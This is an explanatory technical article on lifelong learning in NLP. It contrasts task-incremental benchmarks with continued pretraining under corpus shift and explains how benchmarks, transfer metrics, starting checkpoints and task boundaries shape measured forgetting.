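# Task-incremental lifelong learning benchmarks and pretraining distribution shift in NLP: how they differ and how to evaluate each

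## The two settings and the argument between them

In lifelong learning, or continual learning, a model is trained on data that changes over time, with the aim of adding new learning without overwriting the old. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) study it in two main settings. In one, they take a pretrained language model and train it on a sequence of labelled tasks, such as sorting news stories and then rating reviews. In the other, they continue pretraining the model on raw text while the text itself changes, say from one language to another or from last year's web pages to this year's. Most lifelong learning benchmarks have used task sequences. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts* that task sequences are the less realistic choice, and that forgetting really comes from changes in the raw text.

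### How a language model learns and forgets

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next. It handles text as tokens (words or parts of words), and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of unlabelled text, a corpus, and keep adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, write the quantity that this training lowers as

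$$-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Some models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill in blanked-out words instead, but they too need no labels.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training, and pretraining usually produces many of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose base training had three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. The team released the intermediate checkpoints along with the final ones, and a researcher can use any of them as a starting checkpoint, the one from which an experiment begins.

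A pretrained model can take on a task in two ways. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the usual definitions. Fine-tuning updates the model's weights by training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged from one prompt to the next. The user puts an instruction or some worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. With a handful of examples, this is called "few-shot" learning. For GPT-3, a handful meant 10 to 100, about as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once.

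Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks or text after later training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that training on something new pushes the weights away from the values that suited the old. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed that simple networks lose old material drastically after only a little training on new material, which is why the problem is called "catastrophic forgetting". In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had hoped forgetting would be mild, conjecturing that the many small adjustments a new task requires would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. The same network can learn both sets of material if the training interleaves them, so the problem is the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity.

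That observation suggests a remedy called replay, which mixes earlier data into the training on new data. Replay can be quite sparse. In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019) store examples as they go and retrain on 100 of them after every 10,000 new ones.

### A stream of tasks and a stream of text

The same paper gives a good example of a task stream, a sequence of labelled tasks that a model learns one after another. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues start from BERT and train it on the tasks in four different orderings. In one of them, the model first learns to sort news stories into four topics, then to predict the ratings of Yelp and Amazon reviews, then to sort Yahoo questions into ten categories, and finally to classify encyclopedia entries. Each dataset contributes 115,000 labelled training examples, and the model sees each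 example once. At the end, the researchers test the model on all the datasets together to see whether it can still do the earlier tasks, for example telling sports news from business news.

Chen and colleagues built a stream of shifting pretraining data. Their model trains first on English web pages and Wikipedia (about 146 billion tokens), then on a corpus of other languages (366 billion), and then on social media conversations (174 billion). At each switch, training resumes from the last checkpoint with the same next-token prediction objective. The text is unlabeled, and there is no task to finish. The researchers ask whether the model still predicts English web text well and can still answer questions that depend on what it learned from that text.

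This is a corpus shift, a change in the language, kind or date of the text a model trains on. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a pretrained model on new text. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as a cheaper way to refresh a model's knowledge than retraining from scratch. One of its examples is a Japanese model that researchers made by further pretraining Meta's LLaMA 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English text. The English text in such a mixture serves much the same purpose as replay.

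Recent writers distinguish the two settings in nearly the same way. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to continued pretraining as a change in the unit of learning, from a labelled task to a stream of text.

A task boundary is the point where one segment of a stream ends and the next begins. Boundaries differ in how sharply the data changes and in whether the model receives a signal when it does. The survey *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) addresses the data, distinguishing hard boundaries, where one task's data runs out before the next begins, from blurry ones, where the data of different tasks mix. Boundary-aware methods also receive a signal at the switch, and some cannot work without it because that is when they save a copy of the model or update their store of old examples. In the stream that runs from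 news to encyclopedia entries, the boundaries are hard but the model gets no signal. Corpus shifts can be abrupt too. Chen and colleagues change corpora all at once, and their method needs a signal at each change because it adds new components to the model at that point.

| | Task stream | Corpus shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One pretrained checkpoint, the same for every method under comparison | A pretraining checkpoint; each phase continues from the last |
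| Data | Labelled examples, one task after another | Unlabelled text that changes in language, kind or date |
| Boundaries | Usually sharp; the model may or may not receive a signal | Sharp when developers swap corpora, gradual when the text drifts |
| Update | Fine-tuning on the labels | More next-token training |
| Test | Scores on the earlier tasks | Prediction of the earlier text, and tasks that draw on it |

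### The argument of 2023

Chen and colleagues make their case in a few sentences of their introduction, as the reason for studying corpus shift at all. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Lifelong learning benchmarks start from the same pretrained checkpoint, run through a sequence of downstream tasks, and signal the boundaries between them.
2. Pretraining usually takes no account of the tasks that come later.
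3. Language models are few-shot learners, so a stream of tasks changes the pretrained weights marginally or not at all.
4. So shifts in the pretraining data are what cause real forgetting.

The argument combines two conclusions. The first is that task streams are not the most common situation in practice, and the second is about where forgetting arises. The statements about benchmarks and pretraining mostly concern the first, while the second rests almost entirely on the claim about few-shot learners. That claim supports only half of the second conclusion. If tasks leave the weights unchanged, then they cause no forgetting, but it does not follow that new text does. Showing that requires separate evidence, which Chen and colleagues set out to supply with their three corpora.

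The description of benchmarks is fair as a generalization. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already used similar wording in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, where they complained that earlier work focused on "task-incremental settings with boundary-aware data streams". But they proposed a different alternative, in which a deployed question-answering system learns from its own mistakes while the mix of incoming questions drifts. This still means fine-tuning on labelled examples, so the same complaint about boundaries can lead to either a better task stream or a corpus stream.

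Chen and colleagues offer thin evidence for how researchers usually test lifelong learning methods, citing only Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019). *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* covers image classification, with handwritten digits and small photographs, and treats clear task boundaries as a simplification to get away from. Among NLP benchmarks, the news-to-encyclopedia stream already withholds those boundaries. It also falls outside "task-incremental" learning in the strict sense that van de Ven and colleagues use, where the model always knows which task it faces, because BERT has to choose among the classes of all the datasets at once.

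The claim that pretraining ignores later tasks is outdated for models like Olmo 3, whose training does not divide sharply into task-blind pretraining and task-specific fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the middle stage of training to prepare the model for the stages that follow. The developers knew what kinds of task they were preparing for, although they did not know which tasks each user would bring.

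Which setting is more common depends on whose work is being considered. Shi and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one organisation keeps pretraining a general model and releases new versions, while downstream users, who mostly lack the data and hardware to do this, adapt each release to their own needs. The supplier regularly faces corpus shift, while a hospital that fine-tunes a released model for one job after another faces a stream of tasks, even if suppliers rarely do.

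### Two readings of the few-shot premise

The argument depends on the remaining step, which Chen and colleagues assert without an experiment. They never run a stream of tasks and measure how far the weights move. It is unclear how to design such an experiment, because "few-shot learner" had two meanings by 2023. Their introduction describes both BERT and GPT-3 as models that need very few labelled examples, but people normally fine-tune BERT, whereas Brown and colleagues only prompted GPT-3.

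If the tasks appear only in the prompt, the weights do not change, so no later task can cause forgetting through them. This removes the task stream from training altogether, which is a real answer only if prompting works well enough that nobody needs to fine-tune. Hou and colleagues describe an extension of the same idea, in which a system built around the model keeps memories and reusable skills outside the weights. Testing whether prompting is enough requires comparing it with fine-tuning on the same tasks, including tasks that take more examples than a prompt can hold. Measuring weight change would be pointless because it is zero by definition.

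"Few-shot" learning can also mean fine-tuning a model on only a few examples, which may barely change its weights. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on 16 labelled examples per class. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, train only a small set of parameters, which limits the change by design. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, treat training and prompting as alternative ways to do the same task with the same few examples. A model can therefore learn from little data with or without changes to its weights.

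The phrase "marginal or zero impact" in Chen and colleagues' introduction covers both possibilities. They later write that downstream tasks "marginally update model parameters", which fits fine-tuning better.

On the fine-tuning reading, the premise is an empirical claim that rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that small changes to the weights do little harm, which looks much like the hope of 1986. The second is that what holds for a few dozen examples also holds for much larger datasets. Sixteen examples per class would make 64 examples for the four news topics, whereas the task stream described above uses 115,000, roughly 1,800 times as many. The claim may not hold for a benchmark of that size, let alone for several in a row. A proper test would fine-tune one model on task after task, with small and large training sets, and would track both how far the weights move and how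 the model scores on everything it could do before.

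## How a task-incremental benchmark is built and scored

A task-incremental benchmark is close to the test needed for the few-shot premise, although researchers rarely report how much the weights have changed. Building the benchmark takes five steps.

1. Choose the datasets. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues took five public collections of labelled text and cut each to the size of the smallest, so that no task would dominate. That left 7,600 test examples per task.
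2. Fix an order. Scores can depend heavily on it, so most papers run several. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues drew their four at random.
3. Load the starting checkpoint. For the five datasets this was BERT-base, which has 110 million weights.
4. Train on one task at a time. Once a task is over, its data is gone, apart from any examples that a method has stored for replay. The number of passes over each dataset matters too. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a small network on a stream of rotated handwritten digits. Its final average accuracy was 53% with one pass per task and 43% with five, because the extra passes did more damage to the older tasks.
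5. Test on every task after each stage of training, including the tasks that the model has not reached yet. Many papers test only at the end, which saves time but hides when each loss happened.

Two reference runs help interpret the results. One trains on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting, and the other, the joint-training baseline, trains on all the data at once. On the five datasets, the sequential run averaged 18.4% and the joint run averaged 73.6%.

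The sequential score ranged from 27.8% in the best ordering to 4.5% in the worst, which ends with encyclopedia entries (the DBpedia dataset). Forgetting can't fully explain the 4.5%, because the model scored only 8.1% on DBpedia, which it had just finished training on. A separate model trained on DBpedia alone reached only 30.5%, against 95.9% under joint training, so there was a problem with learning that dataset even without earlier ones. The final average therefore reflects both poor learning and forgetting.

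### What the model knows at test time

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts benchmarks by how they handle task identity at test time. In task-incremental learning, the model is given the task that each test example comes from. In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't given the task and doesn't have to identify it, because the question has the same form in every task. In class-incremental learning, the model isn't given the task and must identify it as part of its answer.

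The same data can be used for all three scenarios. Van de Ven and Tolias split the ten handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and trained a network on one pair after another.

| Scenario | Question at test time | Sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known: which of its two digits is this? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown: is this the first or second digit of its pair? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
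| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20%, so the class-incremental result is close to total forgetting. The domain-incremental result is also poor, since guessing would score 50%.

The same method can score very differently across scenarios. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, scored 98.6% in the task-incremental version and 64.0% in the domain-incremental one, and failed completely in the class-incremental one. Testing only the task-incremental version could make EWC look like a near-complete solution.

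Avoiding forgetting entirely is easy in the strict task-incremental scenario because, as *Three types of incremental learning* points out, a developer can train a separate network for each task. It is harder to share learning between tasks and limit computation.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used two of the three scenarios. Their classification stream is class-incremental, with 33 classes in all because the Yelp and Amazon ratings share the same five. Their question-answering stream, built from SQuAD, QuAC and the two halves of TriviaQA, is domain-incremental because the model's task is always to mark where the answer starts and ends in a passage. Sequential training scored 53.1 on this stream and joint training scored 67.8, measured by word overlap with the right answer. This gap of about 15 points is much smaller than the 55-point gap on the classification stream, but the scenario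 may not account for the whole difference because the question-answering datasets also resemble each other more.

NLP papers often use "task-incremental" more loosely. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any work that fine-tunes a model on a series of tasks to give it new abilities, whether or not the model is given the task's identity at test time. The distinction between task-incremental and class-incremental learning is easy to miss with models that take instructions, because a prompt that lists four news topics to choose from identifies the task as surely as a task number would. Changing the prompt's wording can therefore turn a class-incremental stream into a task-incremental one.

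### From five datasets to fifteen

*Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning* (Hussain, Holla and colleagues, 2021) argued that almost all the forgetting on the five-dataset stream came from the experimental design. The model has a single output layer with one unit per class, and training treats exactly one class as correct. A news story about politics may also be negative in tone, but while the model learns news topics, every update pushes the outputs for the review-rating classes towards zero. Hussain and colleagues recorded the updates to each class and found that the old classes began to receive uniform updates, which carried no information about them, as soon as the task changed. Accuracy on the old tasks fell fastest at that point.

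The labels reveal which task is being trained. All the labels in a training batch come from one dataset, so a method can use them to identify the task and update only the relevant outputs. When Hussain and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, average accuracy at the end of the stream was 72.7%, about one percentage point below joint training.

This result is a weaker criticism than it looks, because separate output layers only work if something picks the right one at test time, when there are no labels to reveal which one that is. In effect, Hussain and colleagues turned a class-incremental stream into a task-incremental one, which the digit experiment had already shown to be much easier.

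The result does show where the damage was, because the rest of BERT kept training through 575,000 examples and could still support all five tasks at the end. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' view that a stream of tasks does little harm to the pretrained weights, even with datasets far larger than a few-shot learner would need. But the test covered only the five tasks in the stream, so BERT may have lost other abilities.

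Hussain and colleagues then designed a replacement called Degree-of-Belief, which turns every task into a true-or-false question. The model reads a text and a statement about it, such as "This implies entailment", and judges whether the statement is true. All tasks can then share one output without contradicting each other, and the model has to work out the task from the wording. The main stream combines yes/no questions, part-of-speech tagging, word senses, relations between named entities, and Yelp reviews, with 10,000 training examples each. The researchers tried all 120 possible task orders and kept the hardest.

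On that stream, sequential training ended at 68.3%, compared with 80.6% for separate models. Most of the statements are false, so a model that has forgotten everything can still score well by answering "false". These scores therefore don't mean that the model forgot less than on the original stream.

The new stream also changed how the methods compared. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had proposed combining replay with a test-time step that finds similar stored examples and briefly fine-tunes the model on them. On their own benchmark, this method scored 70.6% and plain replay scored 57.8%. On the new one, the two scored 76.5% and 76.2%. Part of the reason may be that Hussain and colleagues replayed ten times as much, 100 stored examples for every 1,000 new ones.

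*Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) instead lengthened the stream by adding ten datasets to the original five: four from the GLUE language-understanding collection, five from its harder successor SuperGLUE, and the IMDB film reviews. The added tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. There are three orderings, each with 20, 200 or 1,000 training examples per class. The model is told which task it is doing during both training and testing, so this is task-incremental learning in the strict sense.

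They ran it on BERT-base and on T5-Large, which answers every task by writing text. After sequential fine-tuning, T5-Large averaged 9.7% with 20 examples per class and 7.4% with 1,000. Random guessing on the seven tasks with two possible answers would alone bring the fifteen-task average to about 23%, so the model must often have been writing answers that belonged to other tasks. As with BERT's output layer, a low score can mean that the model no longer answers in the right form, even if it can still tell a good review from a bad one.

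Progressive Prompts, the method the long stream was meant to test, reached 79.5% with 1,000 examples per class. It freezes the model and learns a short series of input vectors for each task, then freezes those vectors when the task ends. Nothing an earlier task relies on changes, so forgetting is impossible. Joint training scored 76.3%, so it is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit.

The short and long streams were both still in use in 2026. *Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran them on T5-Large, and *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used T5-Large and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both papers also use TRACE, a newer set of more varied tasks, but neither uses the true-or-false format.

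The short stream differs slightly between papers. The BERT version has five datasets. The version Razdaibiedina and colleagues used for T5 leaves out Yelp and has three orderings. Han and colleagues list four datasets, and Lu and colleagues list five.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of model. Han and colleagues trained T5-Large and LLaMA-3.1-8B on the tasks in sequence with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and used no protection against forgetting. On the long stream, T5-Large averaged 4.2% and LLaMA averaged 65.9%. On the short stream, LLaMA reached 74.9%, only three points below the best method in the comparison, which leaves little room to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

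### The accuracy matrix

Testing on every task after every stage produces a table of scores, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call $R$. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the model's accuracy on task $j$ after it finishes training on task $i$. Here is an invented example with three tasks. The first row gives the scores of the starting checkpoint.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 20 | 25 |
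| After stage 1 | 80 | 30 | 35 |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 85 | 45 |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

With $T$ tasks, the final average is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

In the example this is (60 + 80 + 90) / 3, or 76.7.

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

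The score on task 1 fell from 80 to 60 and the score on task 2 from 85 to 80, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5) / 2, or −12.5. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means that learning later tasks improved scores on earlier ones.

Forward transfer measures how much the earlier tasks help with a task that the model has not yet trained on:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

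Here $b_i$ is a baseline score on task $i$. Just before training on each task, the model scored 30 on task 2, against a baseline of 20, and 45 on task 3, against a baseline of 25. Forward transfer is therefore (10 + 20) / 2, or 15.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take $b_i$ from a network with random weights, which made sense for the small networks they trained from scratch. For a pretrained language model, that baseline would attribute what the model learned in pretraining to the earlier tasks. The starting checkpoint is a better baseline, so the example uses it.

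Other papers use different formulas for forward transfer. Wu and colleagues describe it much as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do, as an effect on a new task before any training on it, but their formula uses the model's score on that task after it has trained on every task, including that one. The formula also leaves the last task out of the sum. On the example it gives 30 instead of 15. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) subtracts the score of a model trained only on task $i$ from the score just after learning task $i$ in the stream. If such separate models scored 82 on task 2 and 88 on task 3, forward transfer would be 2.5. This is a useful measure of whether earlier tasks help the model learn a new one, but it's a different quantity. Forward-transfer figures from two papers are only comparable if the formulas match.

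Backward transfer can mislead when reported alone, because a model that has learned little can score well simply by having little to forget. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own small network. Training on one task couldn't affect the others, so backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 56%. Their own method, which stores old examples and blocks updates that would raise the error on them, reached 86%.

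Hussain and colleagues use a slightly different measure of forgetting, the best score a task ever reached minus its final score. In the example, this equals backward transfer with the opposite sign. The two measures would differ if task 1 had risen to 84 after stage 2 before dropping to 60. Its forgetting would then be 24, while its backward transfer would still be −20. They also average the accuracy on all tasks after every 500 training examples, which captures dips and recoveries that a test at the end of each stage would miss.

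Han and colleagues report only the final average, arguing that forward and backward transfer depend on task boundaries, which their model doesn't receive. They could still have tested the model at the end of each dataset, because they built the stream and know where the boundaries are. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also withheld the boundaries from their model, but they tracked its accuracy on the first dataset throughout training.

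### What the design does well

Running a task stream takes little compute. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single graphics processor. One run of the main true-or-false stream took about two hours with a reduced test set, so Hussain and colleagues could try all 120 orders. Few groups could repeat the 686-billion-token stream of Chen and colleagues even a few times.

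These benchmarks are also easy to repeat, since the datasets and orderings are published. But researchers often copy old results instead of rerunning the baselines, which introduces errors. Razdaibiedina and colleagues reprint the four sequential scores from the original five-dataset benchmark but number the orderings in reverse, so the 4.5% score appears beside the wrong ordering. Lu and colleagues give scores of 78.0%, 77.7% and 77.9% for Progressive Prompts with T5-Large on the fifteen-task stream, but Razdaibiedina and colleagues reported those exact figures for BERT-base on the five-task stream. Both papers number these orderings 4, 5 and 6, which probably explains the mistake.

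The same method on the same model can score differently from paper to paper. O-LoRA, a form of LoRA that keeps each task's updates orthogonal to those for earlier tasks, averages 75.8% on the short stream with T5-Large in Lu and colleagues' paper and 72.0% in Han and colleagues'. That 3.8-point gap is larger than the 3.1 points by which Lu and colleagues' new method beats O-LoRA, so small improvements on these benchmarks are weak evidence unless one group has run all the methods under the same conditions.

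The best feature of the design is that it can tie a loss to a known task. In the invented example, the score on task 1 fell 10 points while the model trained on task 2 and another 10 while it trained on task 3. Nothing else happened between the tests, so that training caused the losses. Training on any other task might have done the same damage, though. Rerunning the stream with tasks 2 and 3 swapped or replaced would help to settle that.

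## What the starting checkpoint and the task boundaries do to the scores

A model's forgetting score on a benchmark depends on the tasks and their order, but also on which checkpoint the stream starts from and where the designers put the task boundaries.

### One checkpoint for every method

If every method in a comparison starts from the same checkpoint, differences in pretraining can't explain why one scores higher, but the ranking may hold only for that checkpoint. On the short stream, Han and colleagues report that O-LoRA beats plain sequential LoRA by 33 points with T5-Large but loses to it by five points with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

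The two models differ in size, architecture and training text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Outsiders often can't find out, because most developers don't publish their pretraining data. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of text behind a released checkpoint as a black-box assumption on which every forgetting score depends. Publishing the corpus only partly solves this, because developers usually shuffle the text before training, so the training order carries no useful information.

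Pretraining may also have included the benchmark's own datasets. Google trained the original T5 models on web text and labelled tasks, including those in GLUE and SuperGLUE, which supply nine of the fifteen datasets in the long stream. A later release, T5 v1.1, used only web text. If a paper names only "T5-Large", readers can't tell whether the model was trained on more than half of the benchmark before the stream began.

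Such overlap can reduce forgetting as well as raise the initial scores. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests four pipelines with three stages: pretraining, post-training on a chosen dataset, and fine-tuning on something else. In all four, mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining lowered the model's loss on that data after fine-tuning. The last two stages amount to a stream of two tasks, so a model pretrained on some of task 1's data would probably forget task 1 less while learning task 2.

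### Pretrained and random starting weights

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of pretraining by training two copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the five-dataset stream. One copy started from the pretrained weights and the other from random weights, with all other settings the same. Both copies were given the task identity of each example.

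Averaged over five task orders, the pretrained copy lost 16.7 points from its best scores on earlier tasks, and the random copy lost 36.7. The random copy lost more even though it had scored lower just after learning each task, averaging 73.6% compared with 77.7% for the pretrained copy. Even with replay, the random copy lost 21.6 points, more than the pretrained copy lost without any protection against forgetting.

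It is less clear why pretraining helped. For their image experiments, Mehta and colleagues removed 267 classes from the pretraining data because those classes resembled ones in a test set. They describe no such filter for text. DistilBERT's pretraining text includes Wikipedia, the source of the DBpedia entries in the stream, so some of the benefit may come from test material that was already in the pretraining data.

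They also compared several pretrained checkpoints, on the five datasets and on a harder stream of fifteen that they assembled themselves (a different fifteen from those of Razdaibiedina and colleagues). These are the results for four relatives of BERT without any protection against forgetting:

| Checkpoint | Parameters | Forgetting, 5 datasets | Forgetting, 15 datasets | Accuracy just after learning, 15 datasets | Final accuracy, 15 datasets |
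|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 16.7 | 18.8 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 13.6 | 19.2 | 70.8% | 52.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 9.5 | 21.0 | 75.1% | 55.5% |
| BERT-large | 336 million | 10.2 | 23.4 | 75.7% | 53.8% |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that larger models, and models pretrained on more varied text, forget less. The five-dataset column supports this, but the fifteen-dataset column shows the opposite. The stronger checkpoints learned the harder tasks better, so their scores had further to fall, but they still finished ahead of DistilBERT. The evidence for varied text is also weak because it comes from comparing RoBERTa-base with BERT-base, and RoBERTa was trained for longer on about ten times as much text.

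### Distance and curvature

Why would the starting weights matter so much? Mehta and colleagues explain it by the shape of the loss around them, and later work uses the same idea. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage that fine-tuning does to a pretrained model as

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\, \kappa.$$

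Here $L$ is the loss on the pretraining text, $\theta$ is the checkpoint's weights, and $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The curvature $\kappa$ measures how sharply the loss bends upward in the direction of that change. Doubling the size of the change quadruples the forgetting, while doubling the curvature doubles it. The formula assumes that the change is small and that pretraining has brought the loss close to a minimum. When Watts and colleagues compared it with real fine-tuning runs, it usually overestimated the forgetting.

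The argument of 2023 concerns only $\Delta$. Where the curvature is high, its assumption that small changes do little harm fails.

Mehta and colleagues found that, on a stream of image tasks, the weights of pretrained and randomly initialised networks moved about equally far after the first task, but the loss on that task rose much more in the randomly initialised network. The evidence for text is weaker. Their measure of sharpness, based on how much the loss can rise within a small neighbourhood of the weights, was 28.3 for pretrained DistilBERT and 32.7 for the randomly initialised copy on the five datasets. Doubling the neighbourhood's width raised these figures to 129.0 and 213.6.

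### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Pretraining reduces forgetting, but in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where more pretraining increased it. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions.

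Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

All these checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily, so the later checkpoints had seen more text and trained at lower rates. To separate these two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

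They then disturbed the finished models in two ways, by adding random noise to the weights and by fine-tuning. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity on the pretraining text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. With the same amount of noise or the same fine-tuning settings, models with longer pretraining suffered more damage. At first, the improvement in the base model outweighed the extra damage. Beyond some point it no longer did, and further pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse.

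Even with the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, perplexity on the pretraining text eventually got worse with longer pretraining for four of the six fine-tuning datasets. But Springer and colleagues didn't see this worsening in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. It may or may not appear in larger models with more training.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem mainly to the falling learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, for example, the developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and then climbed steeply, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The learning rate is also unlikely to be the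 whole explanation, since the small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a learning rate of zero and the ones trained longer were still more fragile. Longer runs do spend more steps at low rates, though, so the effect of training length is hard to separate from that of the learning rate.

A model's name isn't enough to identify a starting checkpoint. Two checkpoints from the same pretraining run can forget different amounts when they learn the same task.

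### Changing the checkpoint on purpose

Watts and colleagues tried to make checkpoints less fragile by replacing the usual optimizer, AdamW, with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates an update there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

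A model that learns less from fine-tuning often forgets less too, so Watts and colleagues compared models at the same loss on the new data. For 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The SAM models forgot less even though their pretraining loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly worse.

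The larger test started from OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion, once with the standard recipe and once with SAM. The two checkpoints averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on a set of standard benchmarks, so most people would treat them as interchangeable. But the SAM version forgot less than the standard one after fine-tuning: 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another, and 35% less with a set of instructions. SAM didn't reduce forgetting with a music dataset, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

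The choice of optimizer for fine-tuning also affects forgetting. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares AdamW with methods based on Muon, a newer optimizer, at the same loss on the new data. The Muon methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in a small GPT-2-style model and 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M. Some of the extra forgetting may come from switching to Muon after pretraining with AdamW. If so, a benchmark that tests a new optimizer on an old checkpoint partly measures how well the two match.

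### What methods do at a boundary

Many methods for reducing forgetting do something specific when one task ends and the next begins:

| Method | At the boundary | During the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate output heads | Switches to a new output layer | Trains the new layer and the shared weights |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Saves the weights and estimates how important each was to the finished task | Penalises changes to the important weights |
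| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Saves a copy of the model as a "teacher" | Trains the model to match the teacher's outputs as well as the new labels |
| Replay with a quota per task | Chooses which old examples to keep | Mixes them into the new data |

With EWC, the loss during the next task becomes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the saved value of weight $i$, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The boundary determines both the saved values and the data used to estimate importance. If the signal comes late, after the model has begun learning the next task, EWC will protect weights that have already started to change. An LwF teacher saved late would have the same problem.

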